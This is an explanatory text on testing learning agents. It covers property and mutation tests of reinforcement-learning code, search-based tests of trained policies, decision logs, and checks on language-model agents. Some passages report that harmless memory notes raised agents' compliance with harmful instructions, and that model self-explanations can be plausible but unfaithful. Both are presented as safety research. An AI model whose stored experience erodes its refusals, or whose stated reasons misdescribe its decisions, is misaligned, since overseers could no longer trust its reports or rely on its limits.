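# Verifying claims about learning agents with tests, decision logs and self-reports

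## The agent, its decision registers and the claims to be verified

A learning agent is a program that repeatedly chooses actions and whose choices training has shaped or is still shaping. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a number (the reward) and the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to an action. The policy may be a few lines of handwritten code, a lookup table, or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game of chess or a delivery round.

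An action that pays now can cost more later, so many agents keep an estimate of what each action is worth in the long run. This action value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action in a given state and chooses as well as it can afterwards, with distant rewards usually counting for less. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps the values in a table and corrects one entry after every step:

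$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the state and the action just taken, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the entry, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. For example, if the entry is 4.0, the reward is −1 and the best next value is 6.0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bracket comes to −1 + 5.4 − 4.0 = 0.4 and the entry moves to 4.04. If the episode ends at that step, there is no next state, so the middle term drops out and the entry falls to 3.5.

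### A delivery robot and three claims

Builders of such agents often want to say which variable inside the program produced a choice. A decision register is a named internal variable that the program reads when it chooses an action. (This is a working term; there is no established one.) The following delivery robot is invented. It has four registers:

- a battery level, from 0 to 100
- a hazard estimate, from 0 to 1, which the robot computes from its sensors
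- a table of learned values for the actions go, wait and recharge
- an exploration flag, on or off

"Go" means driving the next stretch of the route, and "recharge" means driving to the nearest charging point and charging there. The flag exists because a learner has to try actions it currently rates low in order to correct any wrong ratings. At each step, the program checks the conditions below in order, stops at the first one that holds, and reports which branch determined the action.

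| Order | Condition | Action | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exploration flag on | go, wait or recharge, each equally likely | "exploring" |
| 2 | hazard estimate above 0.8 | wait | "hazard" |
| 3 | battery below 20 | recharge | "battery" |
| 4 | none of these | the action of highest value | "value" |

The robot's builder makes three claims. The hazard claim is that the robot never drives when the hazard estimate is above 0.8. The battery claim is that its battery never reaches zero. The report claim is that its report identifies what made the decision.

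The table alone refutes the hazard claim. When the flag is on, the program never reaches the hazard check, and two of the three random actions involve driving. A tester who watched only for "go" would miss half the violations. The builder can move the hazard check to the top or restrict the claim to runs with the flag off. Verifying the restricted claim requires testing the branch logic over many combinations of register values, including 0.8 itself, and checking that no other part of the program can start the motors. Even then, the claim is only about the estimate. If the estimate is 0.3 while a child steps off the kerb, the robot drives and the claim remains true. Checking whether the estimate tracks real danger requires comparing it with measurements of the world.

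The battery claim depends on facts outside the program, such as how far apart the charging points are and how long hazards last. Suppose waiting uses one point of charge per step. A robot with 15 points left that meets a long storm will wait, because the hazard check comes before the battery check, and its battery will be empty after fifteen steps. So the builder needs known limits on consumption and hazard length, plus either a proof from those limits or long runs under realistic conditions.

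Checking the report claim requires a record made at the moment of choice. Without one, a false report can go unnoticed, for example if the programmer wrote the reporting code separately and it rereads the registers after the action is over. In one such case, the battery is at 20, so the value table decides and the robot drives, which uses two points. The reporting code then reads 18 and prints "battery", which is plausible but false. Comparing the report with the branch actually taken would expose the error. A record can't show whether changing the named register while holding the others fixed would change the action, but an experiment can.

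That experiment matters because a program can have access to a variable without using it. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a small simulated agent with readable internal variables. The agent holds one item of food and can eat it, pass it to a hungry partner, or do nothing. In one version, the agent had access to the partner's energy level, but that level did not feed into the score that ranks the agent's actions. That agent ate the food, as did a version without access. In the coupled version, Sanyal fed the partner's shortfall into the agent's own distress variable, with a weight of 0.95, and the agent passed the food. The task is deterministic, and all 64 reruns of each version gave the same result. Under the definition above, the partner's energy level is a decision register only in the coupled agent.

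### Terms for the evidence

A unit test checks one piece of code on chosen inputs with known right outputs. A test of the Q-learning update could use the numbers worked out earlier and check that the result is 4.04 in the middle of an episode and 3.5 at its end. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that this works for any deterministic component. A property test checks a general condition instead of chosen cases. Ghaffari (2024), in *Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the tester defines properties that should hold for any valid input, and a framework then generates the inputs. For the robot, one such property is that it chooses "wait" whenever the flag is off and the hazard estimate exceeds 0.8.

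An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of every run. The battery claim and the hazard claim are both invariants. Any test also needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an observed output is right. For the update rule, the oracle is arithmetic, and for the robot's choice of branch, it is the table of branches. There may be no good oracle for whether "go" was the best action on a particular wet day, since nobody knows the right answer.

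A decision log stores one entry per decision, with the inputs, the internal variables, the action and the result. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* is looser. It requires that high-risk systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system. A log of events could meet this requirement and still omit the hazard estimate that a given decision depended on.

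A self-report is the agent's own statement of why it acted, such as the word "battery" in the robot's output. It is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, and faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the decision, whether or not it is convincing.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how plausibility and faithfulness differ with the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning and acts on it, whereas an implausible explanation would at least make the judge wary. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

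### Code, policy and continuing learner

"The robot is safe" could be a claim about the learning code, the policy it produced, or an agent that keeps learning during use. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Learning code goes wrong in the same ways as other software. Ghaffari notes that researchers usually have to write their algorithms and applications themselves, which creates a significant risk of error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common bugs, including failing to pass the end of an episode to the value update. In the worked example, that bug would give 4.04 instead of the correct 3.5. The program would not crash, and the robot would keep learning from slightly wrong numbers.

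Faulty code can still produce a policy that scores well. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) planted faults in the data that pass between a simulated environment and the program that trains the agent. They used four standard control tasks, and the faults included stale observations, zeroed rewards and wrongly marked episode ends. They then used the learning curve to check whether the score rose enough during training and whether the final score was close to those of ten fault-free runs. Both checks passed in 728 faulty runs, and 723 of the resulting policies also scored normally when evaluated afterwards in a clean environment. Yet of all 900 runs with such a fault, 888 ended with different weights from the matching fault-free run. On one task, a fault that zeroed every reward made the training log show a perfect score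 of 0, while the policies' true scores were between −1196 and −1639. Gou and Lu also kept a record on each side of the boundary in 585 faulty runs, and comparing the two records step by step revealed the fault in every one of those runs.

Gou and Lu used simulated tasks that give frequent rewards, and they warn that such faults might damage the policy more on harder tasks. That would make the faults easier to notice. Still, their result shows that an agent's good performance does not establish that the code did what its programmers think it did.

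Correct code does not guarantee a good policy either. Training has to stop at some point, and as Ghaffari observes, an agent by then has met only the most likely situations. The robot can therefore have a badly wrong entry for icy hills even if its code is flawless. Claims about a policy need tests of the policy itself. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes tests of whether the trained agent stays safe when the tester places it close to danger, and whether it performs well from a wide variety of states. Where chance plays a part, a claim may need to give a probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. *ProbTest* (2025), a method for unit-testing programs that behave randomly, attaches a probability to each property. In a task where an agent walks along a cliff, the property is that it survives at least 30 steps without falling, and the stated probability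 of failure is 0.001.

All of this assumes that the policy does not change. Many policies don't. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, did not learn during its match against Lee Sedol. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue against it for agents that still receive a reward signal after deployment. They build on Abel and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, who define the continual setting as the one in which the best agents never stop learning. *Position* gives the deployed example of Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers release a new model, gather users' reactions and have the data for the next update within one and a half to two hours. If a test suite took a day to run, the tested policy would already have been replaced by the time the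 results were ready.

Behdin and colleagues' paper defines the difference formally. A policy maps the agent's state to probabilities over actions, and a learning rule maps the agent's whole history to probabilities over policies. A claim about a continuing learner is therefore a claim about every policy the rule might reach, including those it would reach only after a history nobody has tried. Some of these claims can still be verified, because learning usually changes only part of the agent. In the robot, it changes the value table. The hazard branch is outside the table, so with the flag off, the hazard claim stays true however much the robot learns. The battery claim could become false, since new values could send the robot on a long trip with its battery at 21.

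In agents built on language models, the part that changes may not be the network. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes such an agent by four components (model, memory, tools and workflow), any of which an update can alter, and argues that the agent has to remain safe after each update. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how updates to memory can make agents less safe. They kept the weights of seven language models fixed, let agents built on them store notes from harmless tasks, and then gave the agents harmful instructions. On a benchmark of harmful browser tasks, the success rate of those instructions rose from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Certifying these agents by their weights would have missed the change.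 In a related experiment, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length, and the rates on the browser tasks stayed close to their starting values, so the content of the notes was responsible for the increase.

### How a language-model agent differs from the robot

A language model by itself only produces text. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, the model, and the control logic that runs the steps. An outsider can read the prompt, the stored memory, and the name, arguments and result of every tool call. The model's network can't be read in the same way, because it holds billions of numbers and none of them carries a label such as "hazard estimate".

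*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) states invariants for the readable part of an agent, the harness. This is the program around the model that sends it requests, runs the tool calls in its replies and determines which actions need a person's approval. For example, only read-only tool calls may start before the model's reply has ended, and every turn must end with exactly one recorded reason. Joshi tagged 83 such clauses by the evidence from his own harness: 56 tested, 12 believed and 15 open. "Tested" means that a test passed and found no counterexample in the cases tried. He treats the model as untrusted, so its reply counts as a request that the harness may refuse. This helps with hazard claims, because a rule in the harness can block a class of tool calls whatever the network computes, much as the robot's hazard branch overrides its value table.

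The report claim has no such shortcut. The robot's report can copy the label of the branch that ran, but a language model gives its reasons by generating more text, and there is no branch label to compare it with. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that such self-explanations are plausible by default but may not be faithful. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions about faithfulness. Researchers can still alter a readable field, such as a stored memory or a stated constraint, and see whether the action changes accordingly. Jia (2026) does this on a large scale in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, and states that a positive result ties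 the action to the altered field without identifying any mechanism inside the network.

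## Unit tests and property tests of the learning code

The writer of a unit test has to think of each case in advance. A property test avoids this by checking a general condition on generated inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library, and most mainstream languages now have a similar one.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides a property test into a generator, which draws inputs at random from those the program accepts, and an oracle, which checks the condition on each input and its output. Programmers usually write the condition as a predicate, a function that returns true or false. When the predicate returns false, the testing library shrinks the failing input by trying simpler versions and keeping any that still fail. It then reports the simplest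 one it finds as a counterexample. Hypothesis, the main property-testing library for Python, draws 100 inputs per test by default.

### A property test of the robot

Suppose the builder of the delivery robot checks the branch code with four unit tests, all with the exploration flag off.

| Hazard estimate | Battery | Action of highest value | Expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | go | wait |
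| 0.9 | 10 | go | wait |
| 0.8 | 50 | go | go |
| 0.3 | 10 | go | recharge |

All four pass, although the hazard claim is false. The builder never thought of switching the flag on.

A property test of the claim uses the predicate "if the hazard estimate is above 0.8, the action is wait". The generator draws a battery level, a hazard estimate between 0 and 1, three action values, and a flag that is on half the time. A case breaks the predicate if the flag is on (probability 1/2), the estimate is above 0.8 (1/5) and the random action is "go" or "recharge" (2/3). On average, 1 case in 15 breaks it, so the chance that 100 cases all miss the fault is $(14/15)^{100}$, or about 0.1%.

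Suppose the failing case has the flag on, a hazard estimate of 0.93, a battery level of 61 and action values of 3.2, −7.5 and 0.4. The library sets the action values to zero, then the battery level, and the test still fails each time. The test passes if the flag is turned off or the estimate is lowered to 0.8, so the flag must stay on and the estimate must stay above 0.8. The builder receives a case with the flag on, an estimate of 0.81, and zeros everywhere else. The zeros are just the simplest values available, and the empty battery has nothing to do with the fault.

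Shrinking works only if a failing case fails again when rerun. An exploring robot picks "wait" a third of the time, so a faulty case can pass by luck. The test has to use a fixed seed, the number from which the program computes its random choices, so that the same inputs always lead to the same action. Fixing the seed of the test-case generator as well lets a colleague repeat the whole test, but a team that never changes that seed will check the same 100 cases every night.

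The builder fixes the fault by moving exploration below both safety checks. The program now checks the hazard estimate, then the battery, then the flag, and uses the value table last. The property test passes for any seed.

A robot that always waited would pass too. Naziri and colleagues describe the same problem with testing a sorting function. If the test only checks whether the output is in order, a function that loses some of the list will pass. The builder needs to test more properties, for example that the robot recharges whenever the battery is below 20 and the hazard estimate is at most 0.8.

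### A test suite for reinforcement learning

Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to learning code. As far as they know, theirs was the first property-based test suite for reinforcement learning, and Ghaffari retells the work in his thesis. They separate the problem (the simulated task, with its states, actions and rewards) from the algorithm that learns to solve it. Some properties are generic and apply to any problem or algorithm, while others are specific to one. This gives four classes:

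- **Generic problem properties.** Every state the simulator can reach must correspond to a state the learner can represent, and no episode may start in a final state.
- **Specific problem properties.** In a task where a car learns to stop before an obstacle, braking must never move the car backwards.
- **Generic algorithm properties.** The value table must have an entry for every state and action, and every entry must start at zero.
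- **Specific algorithm properties.** An agent that explores at a given rate must choose its actions with the corresponding probabilities.

The property about braking comes from a bug in the researchers' first model of the car. They found that such simple mistakes in the code defining the task cause more trouble in practice than mistakes in the algorithm, because many people run and debug the same algorithms, while every new task has new code. Other developers told them the same, though the researchers offer this as anecdote.

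The value update is harder to test because an error in it may show up only as slow or unstable learning. A tester can work out a few results by hand, such as the 4.04 in the earlier example, but a property test needs the right answer for thousands of random tables.

Varshosaz and colleagues test learning code against an interpreter. They wrote a small notation for the updates of a family of algorithms, including Q-learning and SARSA. A short formula in this notation specifies how many steps the agent takes before the update and how it estimates the value of later steps. The interpreter carries out the update that the formula describes. The test gives the same table, state and action to the interpreter and to the ordinary code. Because the environment and the policy may involve chance, the test repeats this many times and checks whether the average difference between the two results is close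 to zero. Compiler engineers have long tested compilers against interpreters, but few others use this method.

One algorithm can also serve as the oracle for another. SARSA updates an entry using the value of the action the agent will take next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. If the robot's next action is worth 2.0 and the best is worth 6.0, SARSA changes the entry of 4.0 to 3.68 and Q-learning changes it to 4.04. If the agent always takes the best action, both give 4.04, so any difference between the two programs' results means that at least one has a bug.

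The researchers used mutation testing to evaluate the test suite. A tool makes many copies of the program (mutants), each with one small fault, such as a reversed comparison. The tests kill a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the percentage of valid mutants killed.

| Problem | States the learner distinguishes | Tests | Killed | Survived | Score |
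|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pumping | 92,160 | 31 | 43 | 16 | 73% |
| Mountain car | 121 | 20 | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Golf | 10 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Simple maze | 12 | 15 | 26 | 2 | 93% |
| Cliff walking | 38 | 13 | 31 | 1 | 97% |
| Braking car | 12 | 17 | 25 | 0 | 100% |
| Windy grid | 70 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Bandit (a choice with no states) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

The tests killed 167 of 194 valid mutants (86%). They killed at least 90% on six of the eight problems, but less on the two with the most states. The lowest score was on one of these two, the pumping problem, an industrial case that the researchers developed with a water utility. The higher scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well the tests would work on larger systems.

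The generic tests did well, considering that programmers can reuse them without extra work. On their own, they scored above 48% on every problem except pumping. Most of the bugs they caught were in the code that translates the simulator's state for the learner and the code that detects the end of an episode.

Ghaffari gives two reasons why mutants survived. First, the generators often failed to produce extreme values, and a fault at the edge of a range shows up only there. In the robot, changing "above 0.8" to "0.8 or above" alters the action only when the estimate is exactly 0.8, which a uniform random draw almost never produces. The third unit test in the builder's table would catch this change, which is a good reason to keep hand-picked cases alongside generated ones. Second, in the pumping problem, some code chooses between outcomes whose ranges overlap. A result in the overlap is correct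 under either choice, so testing that result can't reveal a wrong choice.

There is much less evidence about the learning algorithms themselves. The mutation tool could not alter arithmetic in Scala, the project's language, so the researchers used a script to plant 11 faults in SARSA and a variant of it. The compiler rejected the five that swapped multiplication and division, and the tests caught the other six, which swapped plus and minus. Catching six faults of one kind is little evidence that the tests would catch subtler ones, such as failing to pass on the end of an episode.

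### Testing a random choice

A single choice cannot show whether an agent explores at the right rate, because exploration is random. Suppose the robot's exploration flag comes on in a tenth of all steps, and the robot then picks each of its three actions with equal probability. It still picks the best action in a third of those steps, so if no safety check applies, it should choose another action in $0.1 \times 2/3$, or about 6.7%, of all steps. A programmer can easily make the mistake of exploring only among the other two actions, which raises the figure to 10%.

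A test can count how often the robot passes over the best action in $n$ choices. If the true rate is $p$, the count averages $np$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The test below fails the code when the count reaches a limit roughly halfway between the averages for correct and faulty code.

| | 100 choices | 2,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average count, correct code | 6.7 | 133 |
| Average count, faulty code | 10 | 200 |
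| Standard deviation, correct code | 2.5 | 11 |
| Test fails at a count of | 9 | 167 |
| Correct code fails | 22% of runs | 0.2% of runs |
| Faulty code passes | 32% of runs | 0.5% of runs |

With 100 choices, the averages are only 1.3 standard deviations apart, so the test is wrong too often to be useful. With 2,000 choices, they are six standard deviations apart.

Varshosaz and colleagues use a Bayesian version. They start from a weak assumption about the rate, update it with the counts, and check where the resulting probability lies. Their written specification requires 94% of that probability to fall in a small interval around the correct rate, which is 6.7% here. The simplified code in the paper requires only that 94% fall below the exploration rate, which is 10% here. This would usually catch the robot's bug, since the faulty rate is exactly 10%, but it would also pass an agent that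 never explores. The researchers acknowledge that a test with a proper interval would be better.

Tests like these sometimes fail on correct code. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per run, a team that runs the test 50 times a day will get a false alarm about every ten days. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but lets more bugs through, and using more samples takes more time. Varshosaz and colleagues set their thresholds by trial and error. Their tests also compare only averages, so they could miss a bug that makes learning more erratic but leaves the average value right.

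### Mutants of agents with neural networks

It is harder to tell whether a mutation lowered an agent's score when the agent is a neural network. Two training runs with the same code and different seeds produce different policies, so a mutant may score lower than the original because of its seed rather than the mutation.

In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) train a group of healthy agents and a group of faulty ones, then compare their rewards. Under one definition they examine, a mutant counts as killed if the difference is statistically significant and at least half a standard deviation. The faults include noise in the reward, a missing final state, and the wrong formula for training the network. The test cases are altered environments. For example, in the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, they change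 the mass of the cart or the pole. They found that whether a mutant counts as killed can depend on the definition used, so mutation scores from different studies may not be comparable.

The planted faults should also resemble the ones developers make. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, examined 2,787 items from question-and-answer sites and code repositories and sorted the faults they found into a taxonomy, which includes training for too few episodes, always starting from the same state, and forgetting to put observations on a common scale. They derived 15 kinds of mutation from the taxonomy and built 8 into a tool. On four simulated tasks, the tool distinguished strong sets of test scenarios from weak ones better than Tambon and colleagues' tool did.

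Comparing rewards can miss faults, though. Gou and Lu's planted faults left the agent's score normal in hundreds of runs, so a test based on rewards would probably have missed many of those mutants. A unit test of the faulty component doesn't depend on the score and takes seconds instead of dozens of training runs.

### Language-model agents with canned replies

A language model can also give different replies to the same request. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, by engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, handles this by replacing the model with a mock, a stand-in that accepts the same calls and returns replies the tester wrote in advance. The rest of the agent runs as usual, and the test checks the trace, a record of the agent's steps, for the expected tool calls.

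One of their agents helps drivers with their cars. One test of this agent uses canned replies for the greeting and the vehicle diagnosis, then switches to the real model when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked one with the right appointment number and reason. The test doesn't check the wording of the agent's answer, so testers can translate the driver's side of a conversation and keep the same checks.

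Canned replies are useful for testing claims that an agent never does something. The tester can write a reply that requests a forbidden action, such as deleting a customer's account, and check that the surrounding program blocks it. The real model might not produce such a reply once in a thousand trials. Because the tester wrote the reply, the test doesn't show how often the real model would produce one, or whether it would reach the same result another way.

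The engineers also warn against replacing too many components with mocks, because a test that uses only mocks shows little about how the real components work together. Their tests of the drivers' agent executed 96% of the code's statements and branches, but a test can run a line without detecting that its result is wrong. The engineers report easier debugging and earlier detection of faults, but they did not compare projects with and without such tests.

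Few projects seem to test this thoroughly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that tests of boundary cases, hostile inputs and failures over several tool calls are rare. The study covers only what is in the public repositories, so companies may test more in private.

### Property tests written by AI systems

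Programmers use property tests less than ordinary unit tests, largely because good properties are hard to think of. Language models can now propose properties and write the generators.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 read 100 popular Python packages, write and run property tests, and report apparent bugs. It produced 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them, drawn from the 80% that the model had ranked highest, and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be real and worth reporting. One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative ones. The maintainers accepted a fix. Each real bug cost about $10 to find.

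A review like this can't show how many bugs the agent missed. To measure this, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, none of which were caught by the libraries' own tests. The nine models they tested found between 42% and 83% of the bugs when told to write property tests from the documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%, but only 39% when given the looser instruction to write a test that fails, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. It is therefore better to ask an AI system that is testing learning code to cover the whole specification.

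Jing and colleagues also looked at a sample of the failures. In 31% of those from property tests, the model's test discarded exactly the inputs that trigger the bug. In another 31%, the generator's range didn't include them. A test of the robot could miss a bug in either way, by discarding every case with the flag on or by drawing hazard estimates only up to 0.8. It would pass without ever trying the dangerous case, and the result wouldn't show the omission. A simple precaution is to count how many generated cases meet the property's condition.

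By October 2026, AI-written property tests were finding bugs in much larger programs. Naziri and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and another model to test ten of them, including the database PostgreSQL, the compiler Clang, and the neural network libraries PyTorch and JAX. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136, including at least one in each program, and rejected 3. The raw test failures had to be sorted first, because only 9 of a random sample of 30 pointed to real bugs. These studies tested general software, not learning agents in particular, but an agent's update rule and branch logic are also ordinary code.

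### Properties copied from the code

An AI system that reads the robot's original code will see that the flag comes before the hazard check. It might conclude that this order is intended and write the property "when the flag is on, each action is equally likely, whatever the hazard estimate". The test then passes on the faulty robot and fails once the builder moves exploration below the safety checks, which makes the correction look like a bug.

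*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which the share of faults that tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when language models generated the tests from faulty code. Developers often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much code they run, and a test that repeats the program's mistake does well on both measures.

The property being tested should come from a source other than the code under test. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) leaves the faulty program out of the prompt and asks the model to work out the expected result from a description of the task. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests. Human testers also need an independent source for the property. Varshosaz and colleagues point out that if the program and its specification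 are essentially the same code, the test compares the code with itself.

Documentation doesn't always make clear what a program should do. Maaz and colleagues' agent reported a bug in a class called LookupDict because it did not behave like a Python dictionary, as its name and parent class suggest it should. The maintainer had already explained that it was never meant to. For the robot, the builder's claims are the best guide to correct behavior, since they state what it must do without reference to how the code does it.

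### Correct code and a bad policy

The robot's wrong entry for icy hills, mentioned earlier, can arise even if the code passes every test in this section. Suppose the table starts at zero, the update is correct and the robot explores in a tenth of its steps, as intended. The robot loses one point of reward at every step. During training it reaches an icy hill only twice, trying "wait" once and "recharge" once. If the best value in the next state is still zero, both entries fall to −0.1. The entry for "go" stays at zero because the robot has never tried it.

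After training, the robot returns to the hill with a full battery. Its sensors don't detect ice, so the hazard estimate is low. The flag is off, zero is the highest of the three values, and the robot drives. The code has done what its specification requires, so the problem shows up only if someone tests the policy in that state or one like it.

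## Tests of a trained policy and of its internal predictions

Suppose a tester puts the trained robot on the icy hill and it drives. To call this a failure, the tester has to know that driving was the wrong choice. Perhaps the hill is passable and waiting would only drain the battery. A tester can check ordinary code against a specification, but the builder trained the policy because nobody could write down the right action for every state. Software engineers call the difficulty of determining the correct behavior for a test the oracle problem.

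Measuring performance doesn't always show whether a trained policy is correct. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe two controllers that balance a pendulum upright, neither of which is incorrect. One steadies it in 10 seconds on average but overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while the other takes 15 seconds and overshoots by at most 5.

People who watch a trained agent may also fail to tell whether the program that trained it has a bug. Zhang and colleagues prepared 112 versions of three learning programs, half of them with a hidden bug, and recorded six runs of agents trained by each. Three people with computing degrees looked for faulty behavior in the recordings, and a program counted as buggy if any of its six runs looked abnormal. They flagged 38 of the 56 buggy programs and 38 of the 56 sound ones, so their verdicts were right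 for half the programs, no better than chance. The judges spent only about half a minute on each recording, and the scoring rule magnified their mistakes. A judge with a one-in-six chance of wrongly flagging each recording would flag about two-thirds of the sound programs.

Zhang and colleagues instead train agents on artificial tasks with a known solution. They generated 20 simple systems for which control theory guarantees that some controller always lowers an energy-like quantity, then checked whether the trained agents lowered it too. The best of 15 settings classified 80% of the learning programs correctly. However, this tests the learning program, and a delivery round has no such known solution.

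Testers usually hold a particular policy to a weaker standard than choosing the best action. They check whether the agent runs into an avoidable disaster, whether it treats related situations consistently, whether a stated property holds throughout a range of states, or whether the agent's own predictions are possible.

### Starting the agent close to danger

In ordinary runs, an agent may rarely get into trouble, so search-based testing looks for dangerous situations first. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers tested agents trained on Super Mario Bros., a video game in which a character runs through a level full of pits and enemies. Their safety test has four steps:

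1. A search program plays the level by trying one action after another. When the character dies, the program backs up to the last state with an untried action and continues from there.
2. Once the program reaches the end of the level, it keeps the successful sequence of actions as a reference run.
3. It marks the states on this run where it had to back up. At each of these boundary states, one choice led to a dead end and another led on to the goal.
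4. The tester replays the reference run up to a boundary state and hands control to the trained agent for 40 steps. The agent fails if the character dies.

Nobody has to know the best action. Death is easy to detect, and the reference run shows that the agent could have survived.

The delivery robot has boundary states too. Suppose driving one stretch uses two points of charge and the nearest charging point is ten stretches back. With 21 points left, the robot can get there with one point to spare. If it drives one stretch further, it will have 19 points and need 22. The battery check will then send it to recharge, but too late. A search working backward from this dead end would mark the state with 21 points as a boundary state. If the trained robot chooses "go" there, it fails the test.

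One action can have several outcomes by chance, which complicates the search. If the rarest outcome has probability $p$, the program must repeat the action $\log(1-c)/\log(1-p)$ times to see that outcome with probability $c$. For $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, this is 22 repetitions. A reference run may also have succeeded by luck, which would make a later failure weaker evidence against the policy. The researchers therefore ran every test ten times and reported the share of failures.

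After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with the most available moves failed about 38% of the tests at boundary states. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10%. The first agent did best at the early boundary states, which it had practiced most. Starting it a few steps before or after a boundary state exposed further failures. Finding the reference run took a few minutes on a laptop, while training had taken days on a computing cluster.

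A high score was an imperfect sign of safety. Agents that scored well usually failed less, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and failures across agents and stages of training. But among the agents with little training, the safest one had the lowest score. When the researchers made the penalty for dying larger relative to the other rewards, the resulting agents were less safe in all but one comparison.

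These percentages are not accident rates, because an agent that fails 38% of tests near danger may seldom get near danger in normal play. Only long runs can show how often it gets there.

Many tools search without a reference run. *Gimitest* (2026) describes searches that use genetic algorithms or learned models to look for states in which the agent fails. Some of those states may be impossible for any agent, so failing there would not reveal a fault in the one being tested. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) checked for this by running a group of strong policies on tests generated for four small arcade games. They counted a test as solvable if at least one policy survived its first ten steps. About 40% to 90% of the tests were solvable, depending on the game and the generator. The remaining tests may be impossible, or all the policies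 may have the same weakness.

Failure counts can mislead in other ways. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that failures recorded during training may be out of date, because the final agent may have learned to handle those situations. A search that starts from known failures can also find the same ones again and count them as new. The remedy is to rerun every case with the final agent and count only new failures.

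None of this reveals an agent that is safe but wasteful. *Learning from the Test* (2026) criticizes existing methods for focusing on catastrophes such as collisions and largely ignoring whether decisions are optimal. It reuses the data from safety tests to train challenger agents. If a challenger does better from the same state, the original agent's decisions from that state were not optimal, even if nobody knows what the optimal ones are.

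### Comparing related situations

A metamorphic relation avoids the oracle problem by comparing two runs instead of judging one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, propose nine such relations for learning agents. One of them says that a slight change to the starting state should change the action only slightly:

$$s' = s + \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \lVert \pi(s') - \pi(s) \rVert < \tau$$

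Here $s$ is the original starting state, $\delta$ is a small disturbance, $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy chooses in $s$, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. For example, moving a car slightly to one side should only slightly change how it steers. If the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, it must choose the same action in both states. Another relation requires two runs from the same state to collect nearly the same rewards.

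Li and colleagues evaluated the relations with mutation testing. They damaged the networks of agents trained on three simulated tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs) and used 80 of these damaged versions, or mutants, of each agent. On average, a relation detected 84% of the mutants. The relation on rewards detected about 96%, and every mutant violated at least one of the nine relations.

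But most of these mutants were badly broken. The original agents completed between 90% and 96% of their tasks, while the mutants averaged 7%, 42% and 21% on the three tasks. Only 9 of the 240 did as well as the original. Counting completed tasks would have revealed that most of the others were faulty, so the study is weak evidence that the relations catch subtle faults.

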